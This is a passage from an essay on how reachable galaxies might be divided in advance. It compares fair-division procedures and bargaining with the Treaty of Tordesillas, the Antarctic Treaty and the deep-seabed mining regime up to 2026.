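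The simplest procedure is to split every galaxy equally among the *n* parties. This is proportional and envy-free, and nobody has to reveal what they want. However, it gives everyone neighbours in every galaxy, and nobody gets more than 1/*n*.

A lottery avoids borders inside galaxies. *Fair Division of Indivisible Goods* (2022) describes randomisation as a typical way to seek fairness in expectation when goods are indivisible. If two parties tossed a coin for each of 20 billion galaxies, each would typically end up within about 70,000 of an exact half. But a single toss would decide who got Andromeda, and the loser might regret having signed. Lotteries also become riskier with more claimants. If 8 billion people each had an equal chance of winning each galaxy, they would get 2.5 on average, but about 8%, or 650 million people, would get none. Giving everyone two galaxies first and drawing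 lots for the rest would prevent that.

An auction gives each galaxy to the highest bidder, so it takes account of differences in taste, but it also favours people who are already rich. The organisers could instead give everyone the same budget in a currency that buys only galaxies. If everyone then faced the same prices, nobody would have reason to envy another buyer's collection, because they could have bought it themselves.

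Under "one cuts, the other chooses", one party divides the resources into two piles that it considers equal, and the other takes its favourite. *Fair Division of Indivisible Items* (2025) confirms that the result is proportional and envy-free. Negotiators used a version of this for the deep seabed. For more than two claimants, Steinhaus's students Banach and Knaster devised the last-diminisher method. One of the *n* claimants marks off a piece they value at 1/*n* of the total, and each of the others in turn may trim it if they think it is worth more. The last person to trim the piece takes it, or the first claimant does if nobody trims it. The others then start again with what is left. Everyone gets at least 1/*n* by their own measure, but some may envy others.

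Nash bargaining, named after the mathematician John Nash, takes account of what each party could get without a deal. It selects the division that maximises

(*u*<sub>A</sub> − *d*<sub>A</sub>) × (*u*<sub>B</sub> − *d*<sub>B</sub>),

where *u* is the value a party gets from the deal and *d* is what it would get if negotiations failed. Here, failure would probably mean a race.

### How both sides can get more than half

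Suppose Ana and Ben are dividing a territory whose nearby part contains 1% of the matter. Ana cares mostly about stars close to home, so the nearby part makes up 90% of the territory's value to her. Ben values all matter equally, so the nearby part is worth only 1% of the total to him. If they split both parts equally, each gets 50% of the value. If Ana takes the whole nearby part and Ben takes the rest, she gets 90% by her measure and he gets 99% by his, so neither would want to swap.

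"One cuts, the other chooses" may not produce this division. If Ben cuts without knowing what Ana likes, he might put the nearby part in a pile with just under half of the distant matter, so that each pile contains half of the total. Ana takes the pile with the nearby part, which is worth 95% to her, and Ben gets only half. If he knows what she likes, he can offer her a pile containing slightly more than five-ninths of the nearby part and nothing else. She takes it because it is worth just over half to her, and Ben keeps 99.4%. The procedure guarantees each of them half, but who gets the surplus depends on what they know about each other.

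Nash bargaining does better here. It chooses the division that maximizes the product of the two parties' gains over what they would get without a deal. If Ana and Ben would each get 30% by their own measure without a deal, Ana gets the nearby part and Ben gets everything else. If Ana is much better placed to win a race for the nearby part, so that without a deal she would get 85% and Ben 10%, she gets the nearby part and about a fifth of the distant matter.

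| Procedure | Ana's share by her measure | Ben's share by his measure |
|---|---|---|
| Equal split of everything | 50% | 50% |
| Ben cuts without knowing Ana's values | 95% | 50% |
| Ben cuts knowing Ana's values | just over 50% | 99.4% |
| Nash bargaining, no-deal outcome 30% each | 90% | 99% |
| Nash bargaining, no-deal outcome 85% and 10% | 92% | 79% |

### Trades between value systems, and threats

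In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a similar bargain between moral outlooks. Suppose most people want a future that common sense would call good, while a smaller group are total utilitarians, who want the greatest possible sum of wellbeing. The majority could build its utopia in the Milky Way and leave the other reachable galaxies to the utilitarians. Both groups would get nearly everything they wanted, perhaps even if the utilitarians were a very small minority.

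MacAskill and Moorhouse expect many of the differences that make such trades possible to survive technological progress. Some groups might want star systems with habitable planets, and others might want to preserve beautiful regions. Groups would also differ in how soon they want resources. They could differ in their attitudes to risk too, which would matter because nobody may be able to tell whether aliens have already settled a distant galaxy. Differing predictions about the future would probably become a less common reason to trade if everyone had superintelligent advisers.

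Two groups can also gain by using the same resources for something both value. If one cares only about bliss and the other mainly about wisdom, they could create a society whose members are both blissful and wise. Such a deal is harder to keep than a swap of claims. After a swap, each side only has to stay out of the other's territory, whereas a joint project depends on how people use the shared resources for millions of years. Forethought points out that, from space, computers generating bliss might look much like computers running copies of a particular person. MacAskill and Moorhouse are more hopeful because they think superintelligence could make iron-clad contracts possible.

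Their main worry is threats. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she can threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless he hands over some of his resources. Whether or not Bob gives in, he will probably think the world would have been better without Alice. People with good values may be less willing to make threats, so they could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody carried out a threat. If people did carry them out, the harm could be enormous. On moral views that give bad things more weight than good ones, spending even a small fraction of all resources on carrying out threats could wipe out most of the value of the future.

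Forethought therefore recommends trying hard to prevent such threats, even at considerable sacrifice, but doubts that everyone would accept a legal system that reliably did so. There is little public research on the problem, partly because learning about threats can make people more likely to use them. Dividing the galaxies in advance increases the need for a solution, since every claim gives its holder the means to carry out threats on a huge scale.

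### When everyone wants the same thing

The gains from trade depend on the parties wanting different things. Jankó, Joó and colleagues (2023), in *On Connected Strongly-Proportional Cake-Cutting*, define a division as strongly proportional if everyone gets more than their due share by their own measure. Such a division exists whenever at least two claimants value things differently, even slightly. If all the claimants value everything identically, it is impossible, because one can get more than 1/*n* only if another gets less.

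The pieces may then have to be scattered, which is inconvenient for settlers who want a single territory. If everyone must get one unbroken piece, a difference in values may not be enough to give everyone more than their due share. Jankó and colleagues also consider dividing a circle, which is a better model for slices of sky, and prove that no finite procedure can always determine whether such a division into unbroken slices exists.

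A small disagreement also produces a small gain. If Ana valued the nearby part at 2% instead of 90%, and Ben still valued it at 1%, a division that benefited them equally would give each at most about 50.25% of the total value, by their own valuations.

Claimants can disagree deeply about morality and still value galaxies the same way. Forethought gives the example of Annie and Bob, who both care about worship but believe in different gods. They have little to offer each other because no act of worship could serve both. But either could trade with Claudia, who mostly cares about the environment. Likewise, two groups that each want to fill as much of the universe as possible with their own ideal society will both want all the matter they can get, wherever it is.

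Wealth could make this more common. Once people have all the comforts they can use, they may spend their remaining wealth on desires that have no limit, such as more copies of themselves, more shrines to themselves, or more galaxies for a collection. An agreement signed while people's wants are still more modest could therefore satisfy more people than one signed later.

If Ana and Ben did value everything identically, a division could still spare them the cost of a race, but any increase in Ana's share would come out of Ben's. Nash bargaining would then give Ana

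1/2 + (*d*<sub>A</sub> − *d*<sub>B</sub>)/2

of the total. If each would get 30% without a deal, they split everything equally. If Ana would get 60% and Ben 10%, she gets 75%. She can also improve her share just by making failure worse for Ben: each percentage point that she takes off his no-deal outcome gains her half a point, even if it does nothing for her own. Both would then have a reason to build launchers and weapons before signing, even if they fully expected to reach an agreement. According to *contra the ai 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality*, the AI Futures Project raises the same concern about dividing the future by bargaining power: people would spend the period of rapid AI progress jockeying for position when they should be cooperating to reduce its risks.

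## Dividing unexplored land in advance, from Tordesillas to Antarctica

Governments have twice made agreements about large territories they could barely reach. In 1494 Spain and Portugal drew a line through an ocean they had only begun to cross. This is the closest precedent for dividing the galaxies in advance. In 1959 twelve countries with conflicting interests in Antarctica agreed to leave open who owned it, which is the main alternative to an advance division.

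### What Spain and Portugal knew in 1494

The two crowns had already divided part of the Atlantic in 1479, when Spain kept the Canary Islands and Portugal got everything south of them. In *El Tratado de Tordesillas* (2017), the legal historian Thomas Duve explains that the dividing line was easy to use because it ran east to west, so navigators could find it by measuring their latitude, and because Portuguese sailors already knew much of the coast south of it.

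In March 1493 Columbus came back with news of islands to the west. Pope Alexander VI, who relied on the Spanish monarchs for protection, granted them everything beyond a north–south line 100 leagues west of the Azores and the Cape Verde Islands. Portugal objected and negotiated with Spain directly. The Treaty of Tordesillas, signed on 7 June 1494, moved the line to 370 leagues (very roughly 2,200 kilometres) west of the Cape Verde Islands. All land west of the line, discovered or not, would go to Spain, and all land east of it to Portugal. A country that found land on the other's side had to hand it over.

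The negotiators had reports from Columbus and a few maps, some based on the work of the ancient geographer Ptolemy. According to Duve, both sides thought the world was much smaller than it is, and nobody imagined that the line would cut through a continent. But Portugal knew it wanted to protect its sea route around Africa, and Spain knew it wanted to avoid a war with Portugal while its relations with France were unstable. They could agree quickly because neither knew what it might be giving away. Brazil, which the Portuguese reached in 1500, turned out to extend well east of the line.

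### A boundary nobody could find

To find a north–south line, a navigator has to know their longitude, and nobody could measure that reliably at sea. The treaty therefore included a plan for marking the line. Within ten months, each side would send one or two ships to Gran Canaria, and some of their astronomers and pilots would swap ships. They would sail west together from the Cape Verde Islands and agree on where the 370 leagues ended. The crowns extended the deadline in 1495, but the voyage never took place. Duve thinks this was because nobody yet needed to know exactly where the line was.

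They needed to know once both sides had reached the Moluccas, the spice islands in what is now Indonesia. Portuguese ships arrived from the west in about 1512, and the remains of Magellan's fleet, sailing for Spain, arrived from the east in 1521. By then both crowns assumed that the line continued around the far side of the globe, although the treaty contained no such provision. Duve traces the idea to the 1510s. Mapmakers had begun to show the world as a sphere, which changed what people thought the two crowns had agreed to, and a Spanish official wrote that the pope had divided the world "like an orange".

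The uncertainty rewarded whoever took possession first. In a letter of 1523, translated in the document collection *The Philippine Islands, 1493-1803*, Charles V of Spain argued that he held the Moluccas and that Portugal would have to sue for them. He refused to hand them over in the meantime because it would be "impossible or very difficult to recover what we should restore". He also argued that merely sighting land did not count as having "found" it under the treaty. Spain and Portugal were now disputing who had arrived first, although the treaty should have made the order of arrival irrelevant.

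In the spring of 1524, Spain and Portugal each sent nine judges to the border towns of Badajoz and Elvas to settle who owned the Moluccas. Both agreed not to send trading expeditions there until the end of May. The records show that the lawyers spent seven weeks arguing about which side was the plaintiff. The astronomers and pilots argued about which of the Cape Verde Islands to measure from. Moving the line west in the Atlantic also moved it west in Asia, so the two sides' interests had reversed since 1494. Portugal had then wanted the line as far west as possible, but now wanted to measure from one of the eastern islands, while Spain insisted on the westernmost.

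Those islands were only about four degrees apart, but the globes that the two sides produced on 28 May differed by 46 degrees, or about 5,100 kilometres at the equator. The Moluccas were 137 degrees east of the island of Sal on the Portuguese globe and 183 degrees east of it on the Spanish one. Portugal's half of the world would have ended between 154 and 158 degrees east of Sal, depending on the starting island. Whichever island the judges chose, the Moluccas belonged to Portugal on its own globe and to Spain on the Spanish one. The Moluccas are actually about 150 degrees east of Sal, on Portugal's side.

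The experts were also partisan. Three Spanish advisers remarked that counting fewer leagues to a degree would serve their monarchs, although they then adopted the figure sailors normally used. The Spanish judges accused the Portuguese of shortening distances on their maps for years. Hernando Colón, Columbus's son and one of the Spanish judges, concluded that neither side could convince the other and that only an expedition to measure the size of a degree could settle the question. The Portuguese proposed four astronomical methods and another month to consider them, but the Spanish judges refused, and the talks collapsed.

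If the galaxies were divided into fractions, a similar panel would have to work out which galaxies belonged to each fraction. The judges at Badajoz had little chance of agreeing, because they worked for the claimants and already knew which answer each side needed. The parties to an agreement could avoid this by choosing the measurers and their methods before anyone knew whom the results would favour.

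### Paying to settle the dispute

In 1529 the two crowns gave up trying to determine where the Moluccas were. Under the Treaty of Zaragoza, Portugal paid Spain 350,000 ducats for whatever rights Spain had there. Spain could cancel the sale at any time by returning the money, and both sides would then go back to their original claims. Portugal could still ask for a new panel of experts, and if the panel decided in its favour, Spain would have to refund the payment within four years.

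Princeton University Library's *Lines of Demarcation* attributes the sale partly to Charles's constant need to fund his European wars. By then he and the king of Portugal had also married each other's sisters. Parties without such ties might have found it harder to compromise.

The drafters avoided the problem of measurement by agreeing on a map. They placed a new boundary 297.5 leagues east of the Moluccas, and the kings were to sign and seal two copies of a chart showing the islands and the line. The contract would treat the islands' position on the chart as correct, even if it was wrong. An agreement about galaxies could likewise rely on a particular catalogue, errors included. Someone would probably lose out, but better measurements would not reopen the whole division.

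The treaty also dealt with cheating. If anyone brought home spices of doubtful origin, officials would hold the spices while ships from both countries went to check where they came from. Crews that crossed the line in a storm or by mistake would not be punished, provided they left once they could. If Charles deliberately sent ships across it, he would lose his right to buy back the islands. A side that broke the treaty would forfeit its rights under it and owe 200,000 ducats. In the game described earlier, penalties like these make a division more stable.

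However, no court could collect a fine from a king, so enforcement depended on local strength. The Philippines lay on Portugal's side of the new line. A Spanish expedition that set out for them in 1542 failed, and its survivors surrendered to the Portuguese in the Moluccas. In 1565 another Spanish expedition founded a colony that Portugal could not dislodge, and Spain kept the islands until 1898.

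### Outsiders and inhabitants

Tordesillas helped keep the peace between its signatories. Their men fought in the Moluccas, but the two kingdoms did not go to war over their discoveries in the Atlantic. They also settled their dispute in Asia by negotiation, even though the original treaty did not mention that part of the world. Royal marriages and the threat from other enemies probably helped too, so it is hard to tell how much of the peace was due to the treaty.

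The Treaty of Tordesillas did not restrain countries other than Spain and Portugal. According to Guampedia's *Treaty of Tordesillas*, Francis I of France demanded to see the will in which Adam had excluded him from a share of the world. England sent John Cabot across the Atlantic in 1497. The French founded a colony at what is now Rio de Janeiro in 1555. The Dutch seized Portuguese forts in the Moluccas in 1605 and later held north-eastern Brazil for more than twenty years. The pope had confirmed the treaty in 1506, but Protestant governments did not accept papal authority.

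Leaving these countries out may have seemed harmless in 1494, when Spain and Portugal were far ahead in ocean exploration. Their lead did not last, and countries with no share had nothing to lose by ignoring the agreement. A division of the galaxies between today's two leading AI powers could fail in the same way if a third country or a company caught up before the first launches. Offering shares to parties that cannot yet compete would be safer, and they might accept small ones.

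The people who lived in the divided lands had no say. World History Encyclopedia's *Treaty of Tordesillas* notes that the negotiators did not consider local populations or their borders. Yet the boundary, which nobody could locate, affected how Europeans were supposed to treat them. In 1519 Spain instructed Magellan to make treaties, if he could, with Muslims living in its part of the world, and to use some cruelty as a warning if they refused peace. He was to seize any Muslims he found who came from outside that part, and could sell them as slaves.

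Portuguese settlers in Brazil, meanwhile, moved far beyond the line. In the negotiations for the 1750 Treaty of Madrid, Spain based its claims on Tordesillas, while Portugal relied on possession. The treaty abandoned the old line and largely followed the Portuguese principle that each side should keep what it occupied. The two countries annulled the treaty in 1761 but returned to a similar border in 1777. More than 250 years after Tordesillas, Portugal had gained much more territory because its settlers had ignored the agreement.

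The treaty of 1750 also repeated the worst feature of the original. *Madrid, Treaty of (1750)* describes how Spain agreed to move seven Jesuit missions and 30,000 Guaraní people out of land it was giving to Portugal. Many of the Guaraní fought back, and the Spanish and Portuguese armies joined to defeat them.

### Freezing the claims to Antarctica

By the 1950s, seven countries had claimed parts of Antarctica: Argentina, Australia, Chile, France, New Zealand, Norway and the United Kingdom. Most of the claims were wedges bounded by lines of longitude that met at the South Pole. Surveyors could find these lines, but the British, Argentine and Chilean claims overlapped. In 1952 Argentine forces fired over the heads of a British party landing to rebuild a base. Some countries recognise none of the claims, and others reserve the right to make their own (*Antarctic territorial claims*, Australian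 Antarctic Program). The United States and Russia are in the second group and maintain a "basis of claim" (Secretariat of the Antarctic Treaty, 2020).

The twelve countries that signed the Antarctic Treaty in 1959 did not try to decide who was right. Article IV of the official text, *The Antarctic Treaty* (United Nations Treaty Series, 1961), contains three rules:

- Signing does not mean giving up a claim or a basis for one, or recognising anyone else's.
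- Nothing a country does while the treaty is in force can support, weaken or create a claim.
- No country may make a new claim or enlarge an existing one while the treaty is in force.

The second rule is the most relevant to a race. A country that builds ten research stations gains no more legal right to the land than a country that builds none, so it has less reason to hurry. The treaty also bans military bases and weapons tests, and lets observers from the main parties inspect any station at any time. Each government could tell its citizens that it had conceded nothing, which probably made the treaty much easier to sign than an agreement dividing the land would have been.

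The rule applies only while the treaty lasts, so countries still have some reason to prepare for its end. In late 1977 Argentina flew a pregnant woman to one of its Antarctic bases, and in January 1978 she gave birth there to the first person known to have been born in Antarctica. Under Article IV the birth did not strengthen Argentina's claim, but it might have seemed useful to a government that expected the treaty to collapse one day.

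The treaty is still in force, with more than fifty parties. About thirty of them, which do substantial research in Antarctica, make the decisions at its meetings. Since 1991 any of these countries could have called a conference to review the treaty, but none has. No party has left, and no claimant has dropped its claim. Agreeing on anything new is harder, because decisions need consensus. The associated body for marine life has the same requirement, and Russia and China have repeatedly used it to block new protected areas.

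Admitting newcomers has worked better in Antarctica than it did after Tordesillas. In 1983 Malaysia raised the question of Antarctica at the United Nations, arguing that a small group of countries should not run the continent for everyone else. The Antarctic Treaty was open to any UN member, and Malaysia joined in 2011. Newcomers do not automatically get a vote, but they can earn one by doing research.

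### The minerals convention and the mining ban

A freeze on claims does not determine how people may use the resources. The parties made separate agreements on seals in 1972 and on other marine life in 1980, and the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2013) notes that both commit their members to Article IV, which froze the claims. Countries could therefore regulate hunting and fishing without deciding who owned the territory.

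The Antarctic Treaty countries also tried to agree on rules for minerals before anyone was mining in Antarctica. Under a convention they adopted in 1988, after six years of negotiation, companies could have looked for minerals but would have needed permission to extract them. Member countries would have had to agree unanimously to open an area, and a committee would then have supervised it, with seats reserved for any country that claimed the area. Nineteen countries signed, but the convention could not take effect without the countries that claimed territory. It never came into force, because Australia and France, both claimants, turned against it in 1989 and called for Antarctica to become a protected wilderness.

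In 1991 the parties signed an environmental protocol that bans all mineral activity except scientific research. It took effect in 1998. From 2048, any country with a vote can call a conference to review the protocol. The ban does not expire then, although people often say it does. It would stay until binding rules for mining were in force, but countries that had failed to get the ban changed could withdraw.

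An agreement is fragile when it depends on every important party ratifying it. The convention failed because two governments changed their minds within about a year of the text's adoption. The ban was easier to accept partly because mining under kilometres of ice was not profitable, so governments gave up only a distant possibility. The same might be true if they agreed to divide the galaxies today, but it would stop being true as launches came closer.

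### Where the comparison with galaxies fails

Most galaxies within reach may be empty. If they are, dividing them would not dispossess anyone, unlike the treaties of 1494 and 1750. Those left out of the negotiations would mainly be people not yet born, including the galaxies' future inhabitants, and possibly undetected aliens.

Astronomers can already measure a galaxy's direction very precisely, so a boundary between two slices of sky would be far easier to locate than the line of 1494. They know much less about how much usable matter lies on each side and how far probes will be able to travel. The agreed chart of 1529 is therefore a better model for dividing galaxies than the measuring voyage of 1494.

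Spain and Portugal could also correct their mistakes. A ship could go to the Moluccas and return within a few years, and the kings could then buy, sell or exchange territory. Settlers in most reachable galaxies could never report a mistake to Earth or take part in a new negotiation.

Those left out of the division might also do much worse than outsiders did after Tordesillas. The Dutch were still able to take the Moluccas a century after Portuguese ships first arrived there. If settled galaxies are as hard to conquer as Millidge expects, a country that developed probes a century late might find everything within reach permanently taken. Excluding someone from such a division would be a much greater injustice because it could last far longer than Tordesillas did.

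A freeze on territorial claims, like the one in Article IV of the Antarctic Treaty, would do little to discourage launches. Article IV works because a research station gives a country little real control over Antarctica, and rivals can visit the station, complain about it or build their own nearby. A probe that has built industry around another star may control that system whether or not anyone recognises a claim to it. The parties would therefore also have to ban launches and inspect the places where people could build launchers.

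## How the deep seabed was shared before anyone could mine it

The Antarctic Treaty left open who owned the land, but governments tried to go further with the minerals of the deep seabed and divide them in advance. Between 1967 and 1982 they wrote rules for about half of the ocean floor, decided how to share out the mining sites and designed an organisation to run the system, although nobody could yet mine there at a profit. Nobody has mined there commercially since, but the United States may soon issue the first permit. The seabed therefore shows what can happen to such an agreement as people become able to exploit the resource.

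### Pardo's warning

The resource was manganese nodules, potato-shaped lumps on the ocean floor several kilometres down that also contain nickel, copper and cobalt. Scientists had known about them since the 1870s, but a 1965 book by John Mero led many people to think they would soon be worth mining. The next year President Johnson warned against "a race to grab and to hold the lands under the high seas", as Nandan, Lodge and Rosenne recount in *The Development of the Regime for Deep Seabed Mining* (2002).

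On 1 November 1967 Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, urged governments to consider international control of the ocean floor before individual states took it (UN General Assembly, *First Committee, 1515th Meeting*, 1967). Pardo relied on Mero's estimates that the nodules of the Pacific held enough copper for 6,000 years of world consumption and enough nickel for 150,000. Mining and processing a ton would cost about $28.50, and the metal in it would sell for $40 to $100. Estimates of the total tonnage differed by a factor of nearly 20, but Pardo expected large-scale mining to be possible within a decade.

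Pardo thought military advantage would tempt governments even more than wealth. Missile submarines guaranteed that a country could retaliate after a nuclear attack, because they were then almost impossible to find, but tracking devices on the seabed could expose them. Once one power started occupying the best sites, others would hurry to do the same, and each would try to keep foreign ships away from its installations. A US congressman had asked "why the rush?", since nobody yet had the technology. Pardo replied that governments should consider the question before events became irreversible, which is also the main argument for dividing the galaxies early.

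International law already offered one way to divide the seabed in advance. A 1958 convention gave coastal states rights over the continental shelf to a depth of 200 metres, and beyond that as far as the depth allowed exploitation. The legal scholar Shigeru Oda concluded that the whole ocean floor already belonged to coastal states, and that each could extend its control to the midway line as its technology improved. On that reading, a country that owned a small island such as Clipperton or Easter Island would have rights over a vast area, and landlocked countries would get nothing.

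Pardo also objected that such a division would not hold. He argued that advanced countries would not leave rich deposits alone just because they lay under the theoretical jurisdiction of a state unable to mine them, so any hope poor coastal states had of gaining from the division was an "utter illusion". Countries that can launch probes could likewise ignore the assignment of a galaxy to a country that cannot.

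Later experience suggests that Pardo was too pessimistic, at least about places near the coast. Coastal states now control the resources within 200 nautical miles of their shores, and small Pacific countries with few fishing boats earn much of their income by selling foreign fleets access to these waters. The United States at first denied that they could charge for tuna, but agreed to pay in 1987, after Kiribati sold fishing rights to the Soviet Union. A weak owner can profit from a claim if it can see who is using the resource and can play one great power off against another, but the owner of a remote galaxy could probably do neither.

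### Common heritage, without agreed limits or rules

The common heritage of mankind is a legal status under which no state or person may own a place or its resources, and an international body manages them for everyone's benefit. Under the older freedom of the high seas, nobody owns the fish but anyone may catch and keep them. Nandan and colleagues note that the Law of the Sea Convention never defines common heritage, and they cite an analysis that identifies five elements: no appropriation, shared management, shared benefits, peaceful use, and conservation for future generations.

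The UN General Assembly's *Declaration of Principles Governing the Sea-Bed and the Ocean Floor* (1970) applied this status to the seabed beyond national jurisdiction. It passed by 108 votes to none, with 14 abstentions. But it left the rules for mining to a later treaty and described the limits of the area as "yet to be determined".

Coastal states moved those limits outwards. The Law of the Sea Convention, adopted in 1982, recognised their 200-mile zones and in some places let them claim seabed further out. The zones alone cover more than a third of the ocean and include most of the known offshore oil and gas. The seabed that remained as common heritage was the hardest to use. If an agreement on galaxies let each party decide how far its home territory extended, parties could similarly remove the nearby stars from what is shared.

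Governments also disagreed about what companies could do before there was a treaty. In 1969 the General Assembly voted 62 to 28, with 28 abstentions, to call on everyone to leave the resources alone for the time being. The United States said that this call had no legal force and that mining was a lawful use of the high seas. The 1970 declaration was supposed to settle the question and passed almost unanimously, but governments still disagreed about what it meant. Developing countries thought it ruled out mining until the treaty was in place, while the United States maintained that mining was still lawful.

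In 1974 the company Deepsea Ventures tested the law by claiming exclusive rights to some 60,000 square kilometres of the Pacific seabed. It asked the US State Department to protect its claim, but the department refused to recognise it.

### One area, two mines

Industrialised countries wanted an international authority that would license companies and do little else. Developing countries wanted the authority to do all the mining through a company of its own, the Enterprise. The compromise, which the US secretary of state Henry Kissinger promoted in 1976, was a parallel system in which both could mine. It became part of the 1982 convention, whose Part XI covers the deep seabed and sets up the International Seabed Authority. For nodules, the system works as follows:

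1. A company or state agency, sponsored by a member state, chooses an area with room for two mines.
2. It divides the area into two parts of equal estimated commercial value and gives the Authority its survey data on both.
3. The Authority chooses one part and reserves it for the Enterprise or developing countries.
4. The applicant gets an exclusive contract for the other part.

The two parts need not be next to each other. According to the International Seabed Authority's *Current status of reserved areas with ISA* (2024), a developed state's application for nodules can cover up to 150,000 square kilometres in total, an area larger than Greece. An earlier briefing by the Authority (2019) calls the reserved parts a "site bank".

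This is a version of "one cuts, the other chooses". An applicant that makes one part richer than the other will probably lose the richer part. However, the applicant may know things from its survey that the Authority doesn't. If it hid a rich deposit in the part that looked poorer, the Authority would probably let the applicant keep that part. The rule works only if applicants hand over honest data. A division of galaxies would have the same weakness if the party proposing the two shares had much better telescopes than the party choosing between them.

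The procedure does not require a map of the whole ocean floor, because sites enter the system one application at a time and applicants pay for the surveys. But the first applicant still decides where to look and keeps half of what it finds. The parallel system sets the proportions in advance but not the locations, so arriving first remains an advantage, though a smaller one.

A reserved site is also of little use to a country that cannot mine it. Pardo had raised this problem in 1967, and the 1982 convention tried to solve it by giving the Enterprise technology and money as well as sites. Companies with contracts had to sell the Enterprise their mining technology on fair terms if it could not get equivalent technology on the open market. Member states had to finance its first mine, half through interest-free loans and half by guaranteeing its debts.

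### The refusal and the new bargain of 1994

The conference adopted the convention in April 1982 by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions. The United States voted against it, and the United Kingdom and West Germany abstained and later refused to sign. President Reagan accepted most of the convention but objected to Part XI, which required companies to share their technology and help finance a competitor. It also limited production to protect mines on land, which suited Canada, an exporter of the same metals. Under Part XI, the United States could be outvoted on important decisions, and a later conference could impose amendments without the Senate's approval.

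The United States already had an alternative in its Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act of 1980, which allowed the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) to license American companies to explore and mine in international waters. The law disclaimed any US sovereignty over the sites. In *"Common Heritage" v. "Freedom of the High Seas"* (1982), Van Dyke and Yuen argued that the legal case for mining outside the treaty had logical problems, and that companies would face practical difficulties if they tried it.

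Several other industrialised countries passed similar laws, and in 1984 eight countries, including the United States, agreed not to license overlapping sites. Meanwhile, the commission preparing for the Authority registered sites for India, France, Japan and the Soviet Union. France and Japan took part in both systems. Even governments that disagreed about who had the right to allocate the seabed saw value in avoiding overlapping claims.

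By 1990 metal prices were lower than early enthusiasts had hoped, and the Cold War was ending. The convention was approaching the 60 ratifications it needed to take effect, but most of the countries that could pay for its institutions had not joined. The UN secretary-general began informal talks, which led to a new agreement in July 1994. The International Seabed Authority's *Consolidation of Part XI of the Convention and the Implementation Agreement* (2025) explains that the two texts form a single instrument and that the 1994 agreement prevails where they conflict.

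| Subject | 1982 convention | After the 1994 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | Companies must sell it to the Enterprise if it cannot buy it elsewhere | The Enterprise and developing countries buy it commercially or form joint ventures |
| The Enterprise's first mine | Member states must finance it | Member states need not finance it, and it must begin with joint ventures |
| Production | A ceiling linked to demand for nickel | No ceiling, but restrictions on subsidies |
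| Decisions in the Authority's Council | Large majorities can outvote the main investors | Groups of states, including the main investors, can block most decisions |
| Later amendments | Three-quarters of members can eventually bind the rest | This rule no longer applies |

The ban on national claims, the Authority and the reserved sites all survived. Developing countries kept their sites but lost the guaranteed means of using them. These countries had little choice, because the countries with the technology could wait, and an Authority without rich members would have had no money and no miners to regulate.

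Governments renegotiated the shares before anyone had mined a commercial load. The sites were still split equally, but a site with financing and technology is worth much more than a site alone. The timing made the change easier because no mine had to close and no government lost existing revenue. Parties to a division of the galaxies might face similar pressure if one of them developed probes and then refused to comply without better terms.

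Developing countries gave up much of what Reagan had objected to, and these concessions brought in Germany and the United Kingdom. The convention now has 169 member states as well as the European Union. The United States, the most powerful country outside the convention, has still not joined. President Clinton sent the revised deal to the Senate in 1994, but the Senate has never voted on it.

### Who got the reserved sites

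The Enterprise has never mined anything. Some developing countries have instead sponsored companies that can raise money abroad. Nauru and Tonga, two small Pacific states, sponsor subsidiaries of The Metals Company, a Canadian business. Both subsidiaries hold exploration contracts for sites that the Authority reserved for developing countries.

A company from a rich country now stands to take much of the profit from seabed set aside for poor countries, which one can see as a failure. But Nauru and Tonga would also be paid if mining began, which is better than owning a site that nobody uses. How much they gain depends on their bargaining power, and a state with one sponsored company and no mining experience has little.

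Nauru also used the 1994 agreement to hurry the Authority. Under that agreement, a member state whose company intends to apply for a mining contract can ask the Council to finish the necessary regulations within two years. If the Council misses the deadline, it must still consider the application. Nauru's request in June 2021 forced governments to discuss the rules, but they had not agreed on regulations when the deadline passed in July 2023. They also could not agree on whether the Council would then have to approve a mine. MacAskill's "if… then" agreements on space resources would rely on similar triggers.

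### American permits since 2025

In March 2025 The Metals Company announced that it would seek permission from the United States instead. On 24 April President Trump issued an executive order to speed up licences and permits under the 1980 law, including for international waters. The company's US subsidiary applied five days later. Its application included seabed for which the Nauru-sponsored subsidiary already held a contract from the Authority.

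Other companies have followed. In June 2026 Deep Sea Minerals Corp. said that NOAA had found its application to explore the Pacific seabed in "substantial compliance" with the requirements (Schuler, *NOAA Advances Deep Sea Minerals Application in Latest U.S. Seabed Mining Move*, 2026). NOAA then certified The Metals Company's exploration application, the first such certification since Trump took office. Conservation groups sued on 30 September, complaining that NOAA had withheld the relevant documents from the public (Center for Biological Diversity, *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit*, 2026). The Metals Company expects a decision on its exploration licence and commercial mining permit by mid-December (Marine Technology News, *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month*, 2026).

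The Authority has still not finished its mining code, the regulations that would allow commercial extraction. Its Council met from 13 to 24 July 2026, delayed the rules again and extended a disputed exploration contract, according to Eco-Business in *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules, extends disputed exploration deal*. The annual session then ended without an agreement, the news agency dpa-AFX reported in *Tiefseebergbau* (2026).

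More than 40 member governments, including Brazil, Mexico and the United Kingdom, support a moratorium until scientists know more about the environmental risks (Center for Biological Diversity's *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026)). Others want to start mining. The Council can adopt mining regulations only by consensus, so either side can block the rules the other wants.

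Members have objected to the American route as well. China's foreign ministry said in April 2025 that the executive order violated international law, and the Authority maintains that it alone can manage the international seabed. In July 2025 the Council asked its technical commission to investigate whether contractors were meeting their obligations. The Metals Company subsidiaries sponsored by Nauru and Tonga have since sued the Authority. EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026) describes their cases as the first contentious proceedings before the international chamber for seabed disputes and the first judicial test of the limits on the Authority's discretion.

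### Whether the rules held back a rush

Mining was probably too unprofitable for the rules to matter much at first. In 1968 the UN secretary-general reported that most people in the business considered the nodules' potential highly uncertain and expected it to remain so for years, perhaps for one or two decades. Their view proved much more accurate than Pardo's forecast.

American companies provide a rough test of the treaty's effect, because it did not bind the United States. The United States licensed four groups of companies to explore in 1984, and its law allowed commercial mining from 1988, but none of the four began to mine. Low metal prices would be enough to explain this. Lenders may also have worried that other countries would not recognise the companies' rights, in which case the treaty was part of the reason. Either way, the treaty never had to restrain a company that was confident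 of making a large profit.

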